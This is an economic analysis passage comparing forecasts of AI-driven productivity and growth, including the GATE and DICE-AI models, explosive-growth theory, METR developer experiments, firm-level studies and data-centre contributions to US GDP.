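A larger correction came from the 2030 scenarios, which Peter McCrory worked on, as he did on the November study behind the first estimate. Korinek and colleagues start those scenarios from a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 per task, based on field trials and leading firms. They describe this as about a quarter of the 1.6 from Claude conversations. Using a quarter of the gain in the November calculation would cut its estimate from 1.8 points a year to about 0.45. Anthropic's own economists do not treat the 80% as a typical saving, even though the company has a commercial interest in large numbers.

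### The bank, the OECD and Penn Wharton

Goldman Sachs published its forecast in March 2023, before most of the experiments. As Cunningham records, the bank estimated that two-thirds of jobs were exposed to some automation and that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work. It forecast 1.5 extra points of labour productivity growth a year, but only after wide adoption, so the forecast doesn't imply an extra 1.5 points from 2023 onwards. The bank noted that past booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when half of businesses had adopted the technology.

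Economists at the OECD assumed a 30% cost saving on affected tasks and added two effects that work across industries. When legal or software services become cheaper, every industry that buys them gains. But industries where AI helps little take up a growing share of the economy and pull down average growth. A later version of their paper raises the estimate from 0.25–0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year to 0.3–0.9 (abstract quoted by the Japanese economics blog himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?*, 2025).

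The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI could affect 40% of GDP, that 23% of this would be profitable to automate, and that savings would grow from about 25% to 40%. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.23 and by 0.40 gives 3.7%, which matches the model's projected gain for 2075. Its gain for 2035 is only 1.5%, because it projects that adoption will take decades. Acemoglu's total is for a single decade, so part of the gap between forecasts comes from disagreement about when the gains arrive.

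The table below puts all of these on one scale, percentage points of TFP growth a year. Where a study reports only labour productivity, the table shows its figure multiplied by 0.6, labour's share of income. The OECD reports both measures, and the ratio between them is nearly the same.

| Estimate | Points of TFP growth a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 | 2024 to 2030 |
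| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | To 2035 |
| OECD, first version | 0.25–0.6 | Ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 | 2024 to 2030 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 0.6–0.7 (converted) | Ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | Ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.9 (converted) | Ten years after wide adoption |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.1 | Ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 | 2024 to 2030 |

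Korinek and colleagues classify the forecasts by Penn Wharton, Goldman Sachs, and Aghion and Bunel as similar to their substantial scenario. But on this scale, Penn Wharton's forecast is much closer to their modest scenario.

These yearly rates are mostly a one-time gain divided by the number of years it takes to arrive, which makes them level effects. Aghion and Bunel say this source of extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI. The extra growth would continue only if AI also sped up the discovery of new ideas, which their 0.68-point estimate leaves out. Korinek and colleagues include this effect, but even in their extreme scenario it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They think this is probably too low, because in their model new ideas do not lead to better AI.

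## What happens when AI growth models are pushed beyond the economy we know?

Most task-based forecasts assume that AI will do less than a third of the economy's work. Some economists have modelled what would happen if AI did most of it, including research. Nobody has observed such an economy, so these economists have to extrapolate, as climate modellers do when they apply a damage curve fitted at around 3°C to 6°C of warming.

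### GATE, module by module

Epoch AI's GATE model gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. Its three modules form a loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and AI's work raises output, part of which pays for more computing power.

The first module turns money into "effective compute", the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its software. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and can do roughly 3 × 10²² calculations a year. Studies that Epoch AI cites found that better software halves the computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy every 9 to 16 months. Two things slow the build-up. About 30% of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and very fast expansion costs more, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build.

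The second module turns effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI picks the amount of compute at which AI could do every task, and the number of tenfold increases between the start of significant automation and that point. In between,

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (tenfold increases so far ÷ tenfold increases needed)

where f₀ is the starting share. Suppose AI can already do 10% of tasks. If full automation is nine tenfold increases away, each one adds 10 percentage points. If it is only three away, each one adds 30. AI can also do some tasks beyond its training if it runs for longer, but only up to a limit.

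The third module turns tasks into output:

Y = A × J^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

J is the combined output of all labour tasks, whether people or AI systems do them. K is capital, F is anything in fixed supply, such as land, and A is TFP. Epoch AI holds A constant, so AI speeds up research on chips and software but no other kind of invention. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give households the best consumption over time.

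Growth can still become very fast, because AI turns labour into something that investment can produce. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, gives a simple formula for the case where machines do everything and nothing else is scarce:

growth = s × q − δ

Here s is the share of output invested, q is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. The economy grows 7.5% a year if q is 0.5, s is 25%, and δ is 5%. Growth of 30% would need an investment rate of 70%, or machines that produce nearly three times as much per dollar.

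### Which parts of GATE have data behind them

The evidence is best for the first module, where chip prices, depreciation and past software gains are all on record. It is much weaker for the second. Nobody knows how much compute full automation would take, and Epoch AI chose the straight line between the two points because it is easy to work with. Epoch AI infers even the starting share, by finding the value that makes the model's spending on computing match actual spending, given its other assumptions.

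Epoch AI lists many limits of its model, which can bias the forecasts in different directions. Holding total factor productivity constant may make the forecasts too low. Leaving out the supply of training data may make the model predict automation too early. The model also assumes a planner who counts every benefit of research to society and so invests more in it than competing companies would. It has no wages, prices or interest rates to check against markets, and it treats manual and mental tasks alike, although AI has so far progressed more slowly in the physical world.

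An optional setting makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner considers several curves that are identical up to some point, after which all but one level off. Epoch AI always makes the curve that reaches full automation the true one, so the setting shows how doubt might delay investment, but not what would happen if AI stalled at, say, 60% of tasks.

The model's results surprised its developers. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it had automated around 50 to 70% of them. The default settings produced 23% growth in 2027, which the developers called extremely unlikely.

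### One parameter, twofold or a thousandfold

Much of GATE's result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks, measured by cost, completely free, and the workers and machines that did them move to the remaining tasks. In a model like that of Korinek and colleagues, the cost of producing everything is

P = [sum of (task's share × task's cost^(1−σ))]^(1/(1−σ))

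where every task's cost starts at 1. If σ is below 1, the free tasks drop out of the sum and P falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ)). The same resources can then produce 1/P times as much, so output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table compares this with a change about the size of Acemoglu's, in which tasks worth 5% of costs become 27% cheaper.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of all tasks become free | Tasks worth 5% of costs become 27% cheaper |
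|---|---|---|
| 0 | Output × 2 | +1.4% |
| 0.5 | Output × 4 | +1.5% |
| 0.9 | Output × 1,024 | +1.6% |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels, so freeing half of its resources can only double output. At 0.9, people can live well on much more of what is free and only a little more of everything else. As the elasticity approaches 1, the factor by which output can rise grows without limit.

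We can't tell from GDP data which row is right while AI's effects are small. The rows in the last column differ by 0.2 percentage points in total, whereas US labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025 alone. The same problem arises with climate damage curves that agree near today's temperature but diverge at 6°C.

Spending is a somewhat better guide to the elasticity. After the 27% fall in cost, the cheaper tasks' share of spending would drop from 5% to 3.7% at an elasticity of 0, to 4.3% at 0.5 and to 4.9% at 0.9. Economists can estimate the elasticity from shifts like these, but published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. Even a good estimate from today's economy might not hold once AI does most tasks. GATE uses a single, constant elasticity, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the real pattern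 is probably more complex and will change over time.

At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, making 30% of tasks free would multiply the output of labour tasks by about 2.5. If labour tasks have an exponent of 0.6 in the output formula, GDP would rise by about 70% even with no extra capital. Spread over three years, that is growth of roughly 20% a year, which helps explain why growth takes off so early in GATE.

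The calculation also assumes that displaced workers find other work. If they all stayed idle, making half of tasks free at an elasticity of 0.5 would double output instead of quadrupling it, and at an elasticity of 0 it would add nothing. GATE can model either case, and by default it assumes that workers move freely between tasks.

### AI that produces ideas

AI could also speed up growth by doing research. Models of this usually follow an equation that Epoch AI also uses for hardware and software:

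growth of technology = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ

Suppose technology grows at the rate θR^λA^(−φ), where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and θ is a constant. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If φ is 1 and λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of research raises the growth rate by 41%, but each doubling of technology halves the growth rate. If research rises once and then stays at its new level, growth speeds up for a while and then fades. This is a level effect, meaning that the extra research raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

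Growth keeps accelerating only if better technology leads to enough extra research. With these numbers, research must quadruple each time technology doubles just to keep growth steady. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers might, because a richer economy with better chips can run more of them.

New ideas add very little in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030. Their model covers only a few years, and the extra ideas accumulate slowly. In the model, research also still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do, and research discoveries don't improve AI itself.

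In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two missing feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth in their model becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, where output approaches infinity at a finite date.

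Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other, because one leaves out the feedback that drives the other. A small effect from ideas in the 2030 scenarios is therefore little evidence that the effect would stay small once AI could improve itself. The six-year result also depends on a large assumption, that software research is already fully automated when the simulation starts, so a government can't use it to predict when, or whether, that will happen.

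The value of λ is also extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, research can be split into parallel pieces without limit. In the example above, going from one billion researchers to two billion speeds up progress by the same 41% as going from a thousand to two thousand. The article calls this implausible, since researchers must divide problems into pieces and recombine the results. It still concludes that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it seems.

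### Bottleneck tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most detailed case that growth will speed up slowly. Their model includes automation of both production and research. But its elasticity of substitution is well below 1, so every task is a "weak link" that can hold back the rest. Even if the output of all other tasks were unlimited, a single task would still limit what the economy could produce.

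Under the earlier formula, this delays most of the gain until the last few tasks become free. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 10% of tasks free raises output by only 23%, while making 90% free multiplies it by 100 and making 99% free multiplies it by 10,000.

Jones and Tonetti identify a second factor that slows growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine gets cheaper relative to the worker. They estimate that, in the past, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. With an elasticity of 0.5, if machines took over half of all tasks today and then became 3% more productive each year, output would be only about 15% higher after ten years. If the machines' cost halved every year instead, output would be 3.8 times as high.

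Judging by that calculation, forecasters seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI will get cheaper. Someone who expects its price to fall as fast as software prices have recently will forecast much faster growth than someone who expects it to fall only as fast as machinery prices did in the past, even if the two agree about bottlenecks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has across US business. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner than the benefits, since someone who misuses AI needs to break only one link to do a lot of harm.

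The historical evidence is stronger than in most work on AI and growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of US business TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had never automated any task that people still did in 1950. But they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement", and they warn that the numbers are preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier version of their work in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion became visible only after 2100, though those figures may describe a slower case.

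Critics mostly dispute the timing. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040 but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Historical data can't settle the dispute, because even the computer industry, the fastest case on record, automated its tasks without machines that could do research.

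### What double-digit growth would need

Moll and Imas accept that ordinary growth theory allows explosive growth. They argue that it is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because five things would all have to be true:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on scarce materials, messy jobs or services where they want a human.
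- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and sets off an explosion in technology.

They also suggest forecasting incomes 15 years from now before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows 4.7% a year. One that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This helps catch careless forecasts, but our sense of a plausible income comes from economies that grew slowly, so it is weak evidence about an economy that might grow quickly.

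The condition about spending is the hardest for optimists to meet. If half of all spending goes on tasks that AI then makes 99% cheaper, at an elasticity of 0.5 those tasks end up with only 9% of spending, and making them even cheaper adds little to GDP. Optimists can reply that AI will keep moving on to new tasks before this matters. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) named rapid automation as one of three causes of explosive growth, along with the fast expansion of an AI workforce and the increasing returns it would allow. They examined nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out explosive growth, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely.

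*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that companies' spending on AI implies a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional GDP growth by 2030. Firms are clearly willing to invest, but their spending is weak evidence of how much growth will follow, because the range is so wide and investors can be wrong.

Moll and Imas are least convincing when they say that all five conditions must hold. GATE produces growth above 20% with only part of the economy automated and no research explosion outside chips and software. A single cyberattack that destroyed wealth would lower the level of GDP, but attacks would have to recur to hold down growth for long. Their argument about the timeline is stronger, because GATE reaches its fast growth by assuming that a planner invests optimally and workers change jobs instantly.

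Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and one partner bet $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill, that US GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year up to the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes rebounds from recessions. At these odds, MacAskill's side would profit on average if the chance of such a year is above 20%, so people can take that side and still think explosive growth unlikely.

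### An AI growth path on top of a climate damage curve

Ye and colleagues combined the two kinds of extrapolation in DICE-AI, which adds an AI sector to Nordhaus's climate model. In this version, AI automates tasks and raises productivity growth. Its data centres and the larger economy produce more emissions, but AI also makes production somewhat cleaner and helps people adapt to a warmer climate.

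Two cases are meant to span the published forecasts. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and world GDP per person grows about 2.1% a year from mid-century. In the other, it resembles the Industrial Revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. Without AI, growth in DICE falls to 1.8% by 2100.

| With little climate policy | DICE without AI | AI like information technology | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
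|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO₂ | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2050, per tonne of CO₂ | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2100, per tonne of CO₂ | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |
| Share of AI's economic gain lost to climate costs | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |

The social cost of carbon falls in the slower case because Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people adapt. Without that assumption, the social cost would be $531 in 2100, higher than in DICE without AI. In the faster case, the effect of the much larger economy outweighs any benefit from adaptation. For AI to add nothing to emissions, its everyday uses would have to cut the carbon intensity of the world economy by about 28% in the slower case and 90% in the faster one.

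In the model, an optimal carbon tax reduces the loss to 3.6% of AI's gain in the slower case and 1.1% in the faster one. Climate policy also makes investment in AI more attractive, because the investment earns a better return in a less damaged economy. In the faster case, holding warming below 2°C raises the optimal rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% of output to 12.7%.

The direction of these results is believable, since a larger economy with low carbon prices will tend to emit more. Their sizes depend mostly on the growth path that Ye and colleagues chose. The social cost of carbon in 2100 is eleven times as high in their faster case as in their slower one, and they find that AI's economic prospects matter more than its emissions in deciding how much to invest in AI and in cutting carbon. Even the faster case is mild by the standards of this debate. Its growth rate in 2100 is about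 what Moll and Imas, who are sceptical of explosive growth, expect advanced economies to reach within 15 years.

In the faster case, the planet warms by 4.2°C, just past the range for which Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their damage curve. Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to show the uncertainty in their emissions and temperature paths, but varied only three parameters, which cover adaptation, the carbon intensity of AI and the savings from its everyday uses. They did not vary the growth path within each case or the shape of the damage curve, so their reported ranges leave out two of the largest sources of uncertainty.

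## What do experiments, firm data and national accounts show about AI so far?

Nobody has yet observed the explosive growth that some forecasts predict, but people have used generative AI at work since late 2022, and researchers have measured some of its effects. They mostly find smaller gains when they study larger units. AI has saved people tens of per cent of their time on some tasks and raised productivity by a few per cent in some firms, but its effect on national productivity is still too small to detect with confidence.

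### Experiments on single tasks

When experimenters randomly assign access to AI, keen or skilled people can't choose to join the AI group. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and some could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model. Those with Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. Aghion and Bunel used this programming result in their forecast.

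Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that set exercises like this are unlike most software work and probably resemble a model's training data. Earlier studies of real work found gains of 14 to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code, which can go up without anyone getting more done.

Becker and colleagues at METR, an AI testing group, ran a trial that avoided both problems. They recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on public software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor called Cursor. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists asked to predict the result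 expected a cut of 39%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown applies to people who knew a large, demanding project very well and used models from early 2025. Their wrong guesses about how much time they saved matter more widely, because much of the evidence on AI's benefits comes from asking people for such estimates.

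METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers used agents, AI systems that can carry out a whole task with little supervision.

| Experiment | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
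| Late 2025, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, and METR thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI halves the time needed for a third of a programmer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, the true average saving is 17%. But if the programmer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to report how long each task took.

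A blogger's reanalysis fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut the time programmers took by 6% overall, but by 12% on jobs where they had expected it to save a lot of time.

Self-reported gains are much larger. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged this before. Epoch AI looked at finished work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. But AI models estimated those hours, and the analysis has no comparison group.

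Programming has probably become much faster since early 2025, but no clean experiment has measured by how much. Such experiments are also getting harder to run, because fewer programmers will agree to work without AI.

### From a faster task to a more productive firm

These experiments measure time saved on a task, but a firm sells finished products. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to release a new feature: three to write the code and seven for design, review and testing. If AI halves the coding time, the feature takes 8.5 weeks, or 15% less time. If the reviewers already have more work than they can handle, the team may release no more features than before. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), gives bottlenecks like this as one possible reason why gains on tasks have not shown up in national figures. An experiment on one task can also miss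 gains, such as those from redesigning a product around AI.

Economists compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. The main difficulty is that firms choose whether to adopt it, and a well-run firm may adopt early and also grow faster for other reasons.

Researchers at the BIS and the European Investment Bank tried to get around this in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) by using an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm adopts AI but should not affect its productivity in any other way. In a sample of more than 12,000 European and American firms, they matched each European firm to American firms similar in traits such as industry, size and investment, and used the American firms' adoption rate as the instrument. They estimated that adoption raises labour productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Medium and large firms gained the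 most.

The method removes one source of bias, because a European firm's good management can't cause its American peers to adopt AI, but other sources remain. For example, if demand for an industry's products rises in both Europe and the US, its firms may become more productive and also have more money to spend on AI, and the estimate would wrongly include the whole gain as an effect of AI. The researchers attribute the 4% to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker. Total factor productivity may therefore have risen much less, and the 4% is not comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66%.

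McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* that the first effect of AI in American factories was a loss. They worked with the Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, so they studied AI from before ChatGPT, such as systems that spot defects in photographs of finished goods. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), the same team reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021.

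Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation above average on the team's index had 1.33% lower TFP. When the team used an instrument based on whether a lack of AI skills had held a plant back, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. They apply that figure only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on such skills, not to digitally advanced ones. Even so, 44% is surprisingly large, and plants that lack AI skills may differ from others in ways that affect productivity directly.

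Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. But these results cover only plants that survived. If the early losses drove some plants out of business, the results overstate AI's benefits.

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly official records up to December 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes for those that did not. They found no effect on either pay or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. In an earlier version, which also used differences in employers' policies on AI, Humlum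 and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

Productivity can rise even when pay doesn't, because an employer may keep the gain or a worker may spend the saved hour on something else. AI changed what people did at work, adding tasks such as checking its output. The data end before agents came into wide use.

American evidence suggests that AI may be hurting young workers' job prospects. A study cited in the Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 16% compared with older colleagues and less exposed occupations. The Chinese news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* that the decline came mainly from weaker hiring rather than mass layoffs.

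### How many independent firms, and whose gains?

Schötz's objection to the retracted climate study, that related observations are not independent evidence, applies here too. European firms matched to the same American peers have the same instrument value, so 12,000 firms provide far fewer than 12,000 independent observations. Factories with the same owner share managers, and workers in one office share an employer's policy on AI. Standard errors should therefore be clustered by peer group, company or workplace.

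Comparisons between firms also can't easily show whether adopters' gains came from their rivals. Suppose two firms each sell $100 million of goods a year with the same number of workers, and one uses AI to win $4 million of sales from the other. Sales per worker are then about 8% higher at the adopter than at its rival, but total sales haven't changed. The BIS and European Investment Bank researchers found that adopters' employment did not change, but the adopters could still have taken customers from other firms.

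Comparing AI adopters with everyone else can also miss real gains. If a supplier uses AI to cut its prices, its customers benefit whether or not they use AI themselves, so their gain doesn't appear as a difference between the two groups.

McElheran and colleagues' instrumental-variable estimates put labour productivity about 40% higher at plants that did not use AI but belonged to companies that used it elsewhere. Useful knowledge may have spread between plants, or companies may have moved production away from the plants that AI had disrupted. In the second case, the adopters' losses and their sister plants' gains would partly cancel out.

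### Rapid but shallow adoption

AI use is spreading rapidly, but estimates of its extent vary by survey. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20% of American firms use AI, while estimates from other surveys range from 58 to 78%, according to 金融界's summary of a paper by Carollo and colleagues. The surveys differ in how they word their questions, which firms they cover and how they weight those firms.

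The way a survey weights firms can greatly change its estimate of AI adoption. In the European study, 45% of large firms and 24% of small ones had adopted AI, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. If 95% of firms are small, a survey that counts every firm equally gives an adoption rate of 25%. If large firms employ half of all workers, a survey that weights firms by number of employees gives 34.5%.

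More than 40% of American workers use AI in their jobs, but only about 10% use it every day. Firms mostly use it in a few functions, such as IT, marketing and finance. They use it relatively little in research and development, where AI has its largest effect in most models of very fast growth.

### GDP from building data centres

AI adds to GDP in two ways that a finance ministry should distinguish. Building a data centre adds to GDP as building a bridge does, and the effect fades when construction stops. Using AI adds to GDP if people produce more with the same labour and capital, and that gain can last. The US national accounts have no separate line for either, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

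The building boom is easy to see. According to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and on computers and communications equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

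If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $75 on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 and imports by $75, so GDP rises by only $25. Furman, a former senior economic adviser to President Obama, assumes that 75% of the spending goes on imports. Carollo and colleagues put the share at about half, according to 金融界.

| Way of counting | Addition to US GDP by the third quarter of 2026 |
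|---|---|
| All spending above trend | 1.3% |
| Without imports, if they are half of the spending | 0.65% |
| Without imports, if they are three-quarters of it | 0.3% |
| Furman's simulation of the building boom | 0.3% |
| Furman's simulation, with the rise in AI share prices | 0.6% |

Furman's simulations use the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Higher share prices make households richer, so they spend more. The model also assumes that the central bank responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back other investment such as housing. None of these figures includes productivity gains from using AI.

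The forecasting firm Oxford Economics credits AI with much more, about a third of US growth, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). Furman's 0.6% built up over a little more than two years. If the economy grew about 2% a year in that time, AI accounts for roughly an eighth of the growth. The two estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods and the boom has been speeding up. Soto and colleagues find that AI's contribution also varies a lot from quarter to quarter, because equipment imports arrive in bursts.

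The rest of the dispute is mostly about what the economy would have looked like without the AI boom. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan Chase, objects that "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged", because data centres use land, materials and builders that other projects could have used. Furman's figures are consistent with some crowding out. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, although that fall may have other causes. Furman's simulation gives the more useful estimate for a government that wants to know how much smaller the economy would be without the boom, because it allows for at least some of these reactions. In the same model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of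 a point lower in the year after.

### Is AI use visible in productivity statistics?

US labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues think the extra 1.1 points probably have causes older than AI. Mary Daly, head of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, told Axios (2026) that it is hard to link the surge to AI investment, and that companies say they haven't seen the productivity gains yet.

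The task-based method also suggests that AI played a small role. Korinek and colleagues' estimate of AI's effect by mid-2026, spread over the years since ChatGPT's launch, comes to about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, or at most about a sixth of the pickup. This is only a rough guide, because it depends on their assumed savings per task.

Alex Imas thinks explosive growth is unlikely but is more optimistic about the recent data. He first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains on single tasks were not yet showing up in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs economist Ronnie Walker still found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, although companies reported a median gain of about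 30% in two specific uses.

If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows output per worker in that sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, growing by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026. That was 6.3 times the economy-wide rate of 2.17%. But the ratio was also 6.3 for average yearly growth from 2010 to 2026, at 7.68% and 1.22%. The gap in percentage points has widened, but output per worker was growing faster in this sector than in the economy as a whole long before generative AI. Some of the recent growth may also come from new data-centre equipment rather than from people using AI.

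Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed they are to AI. The more exposed industries seemed to have faster productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly steady over time.

### The productivity J-curve

Optimists have an explanation for weak figures. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a general purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, can lower measured productivity before raising it, so that productivity's path on a graph looks like a J. Suppose a firm's 100 employees normally produce $10 million of goods a year. One year, five of them reorganise the firm around a new technology instead of making goods. Output falls to $9.5 million, so measured productivity falls 5%, although the firm has built something valuable that the statistics don't count. A few years later the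 new methods let the same 100 people produce $11 million, and measured productivity is 10% higher than at the start.

History gives the argument some support. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth took about another decade to pick up. Carollo and colleagues, following Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), think AI has the three features of a general purpose technology: wide use, related inventions and continued improvement. Syverson, in a 2026 paper for the think tank EIG, more cautiously calls AI "plausibly the newest general purpose technology" and leaves open whether it will speed up productivity growth.

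The factory study is the most direct evidence of an early dip. It suggests that firms lose real output while they adjust, so better statistics would not make the loss disappear. Plants that used AI built up stocks of unfinished goods and shed workers. About half of the TFP loss at older plants came from dropping management practices that had worked well. The study covers older kinds of AI in manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in offices.

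During the dip, a technology that will pay off later looks the same as one that never will. The argument is therefore useful only if its supporters say what would prove it wrong, and some tests are possible.

One test is to look for the hidden investment. For measured productivity to be 1% below its true level, American firms would have to be putting work worth about $340 billion a year into reorganisation and training that the accounts don't count. For the gap to grow by a point every year, that uncounted work would have to increase by about another $340 billion each year. Surveys of how employees spend their time should show that much effort. If firms are only buying subscriptions, little investment is going uncounted, and the accounts are not missing much productivity.

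Another test is to follow firms from the year they adopt AI, including those that later close. If early adopters are no more productive than similar firms after five or more years, the later rise in productivity that the J-curve predicts has not appeared. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. Because the information sector was already ahead, economists would need to compare any widening with the earlier trend.

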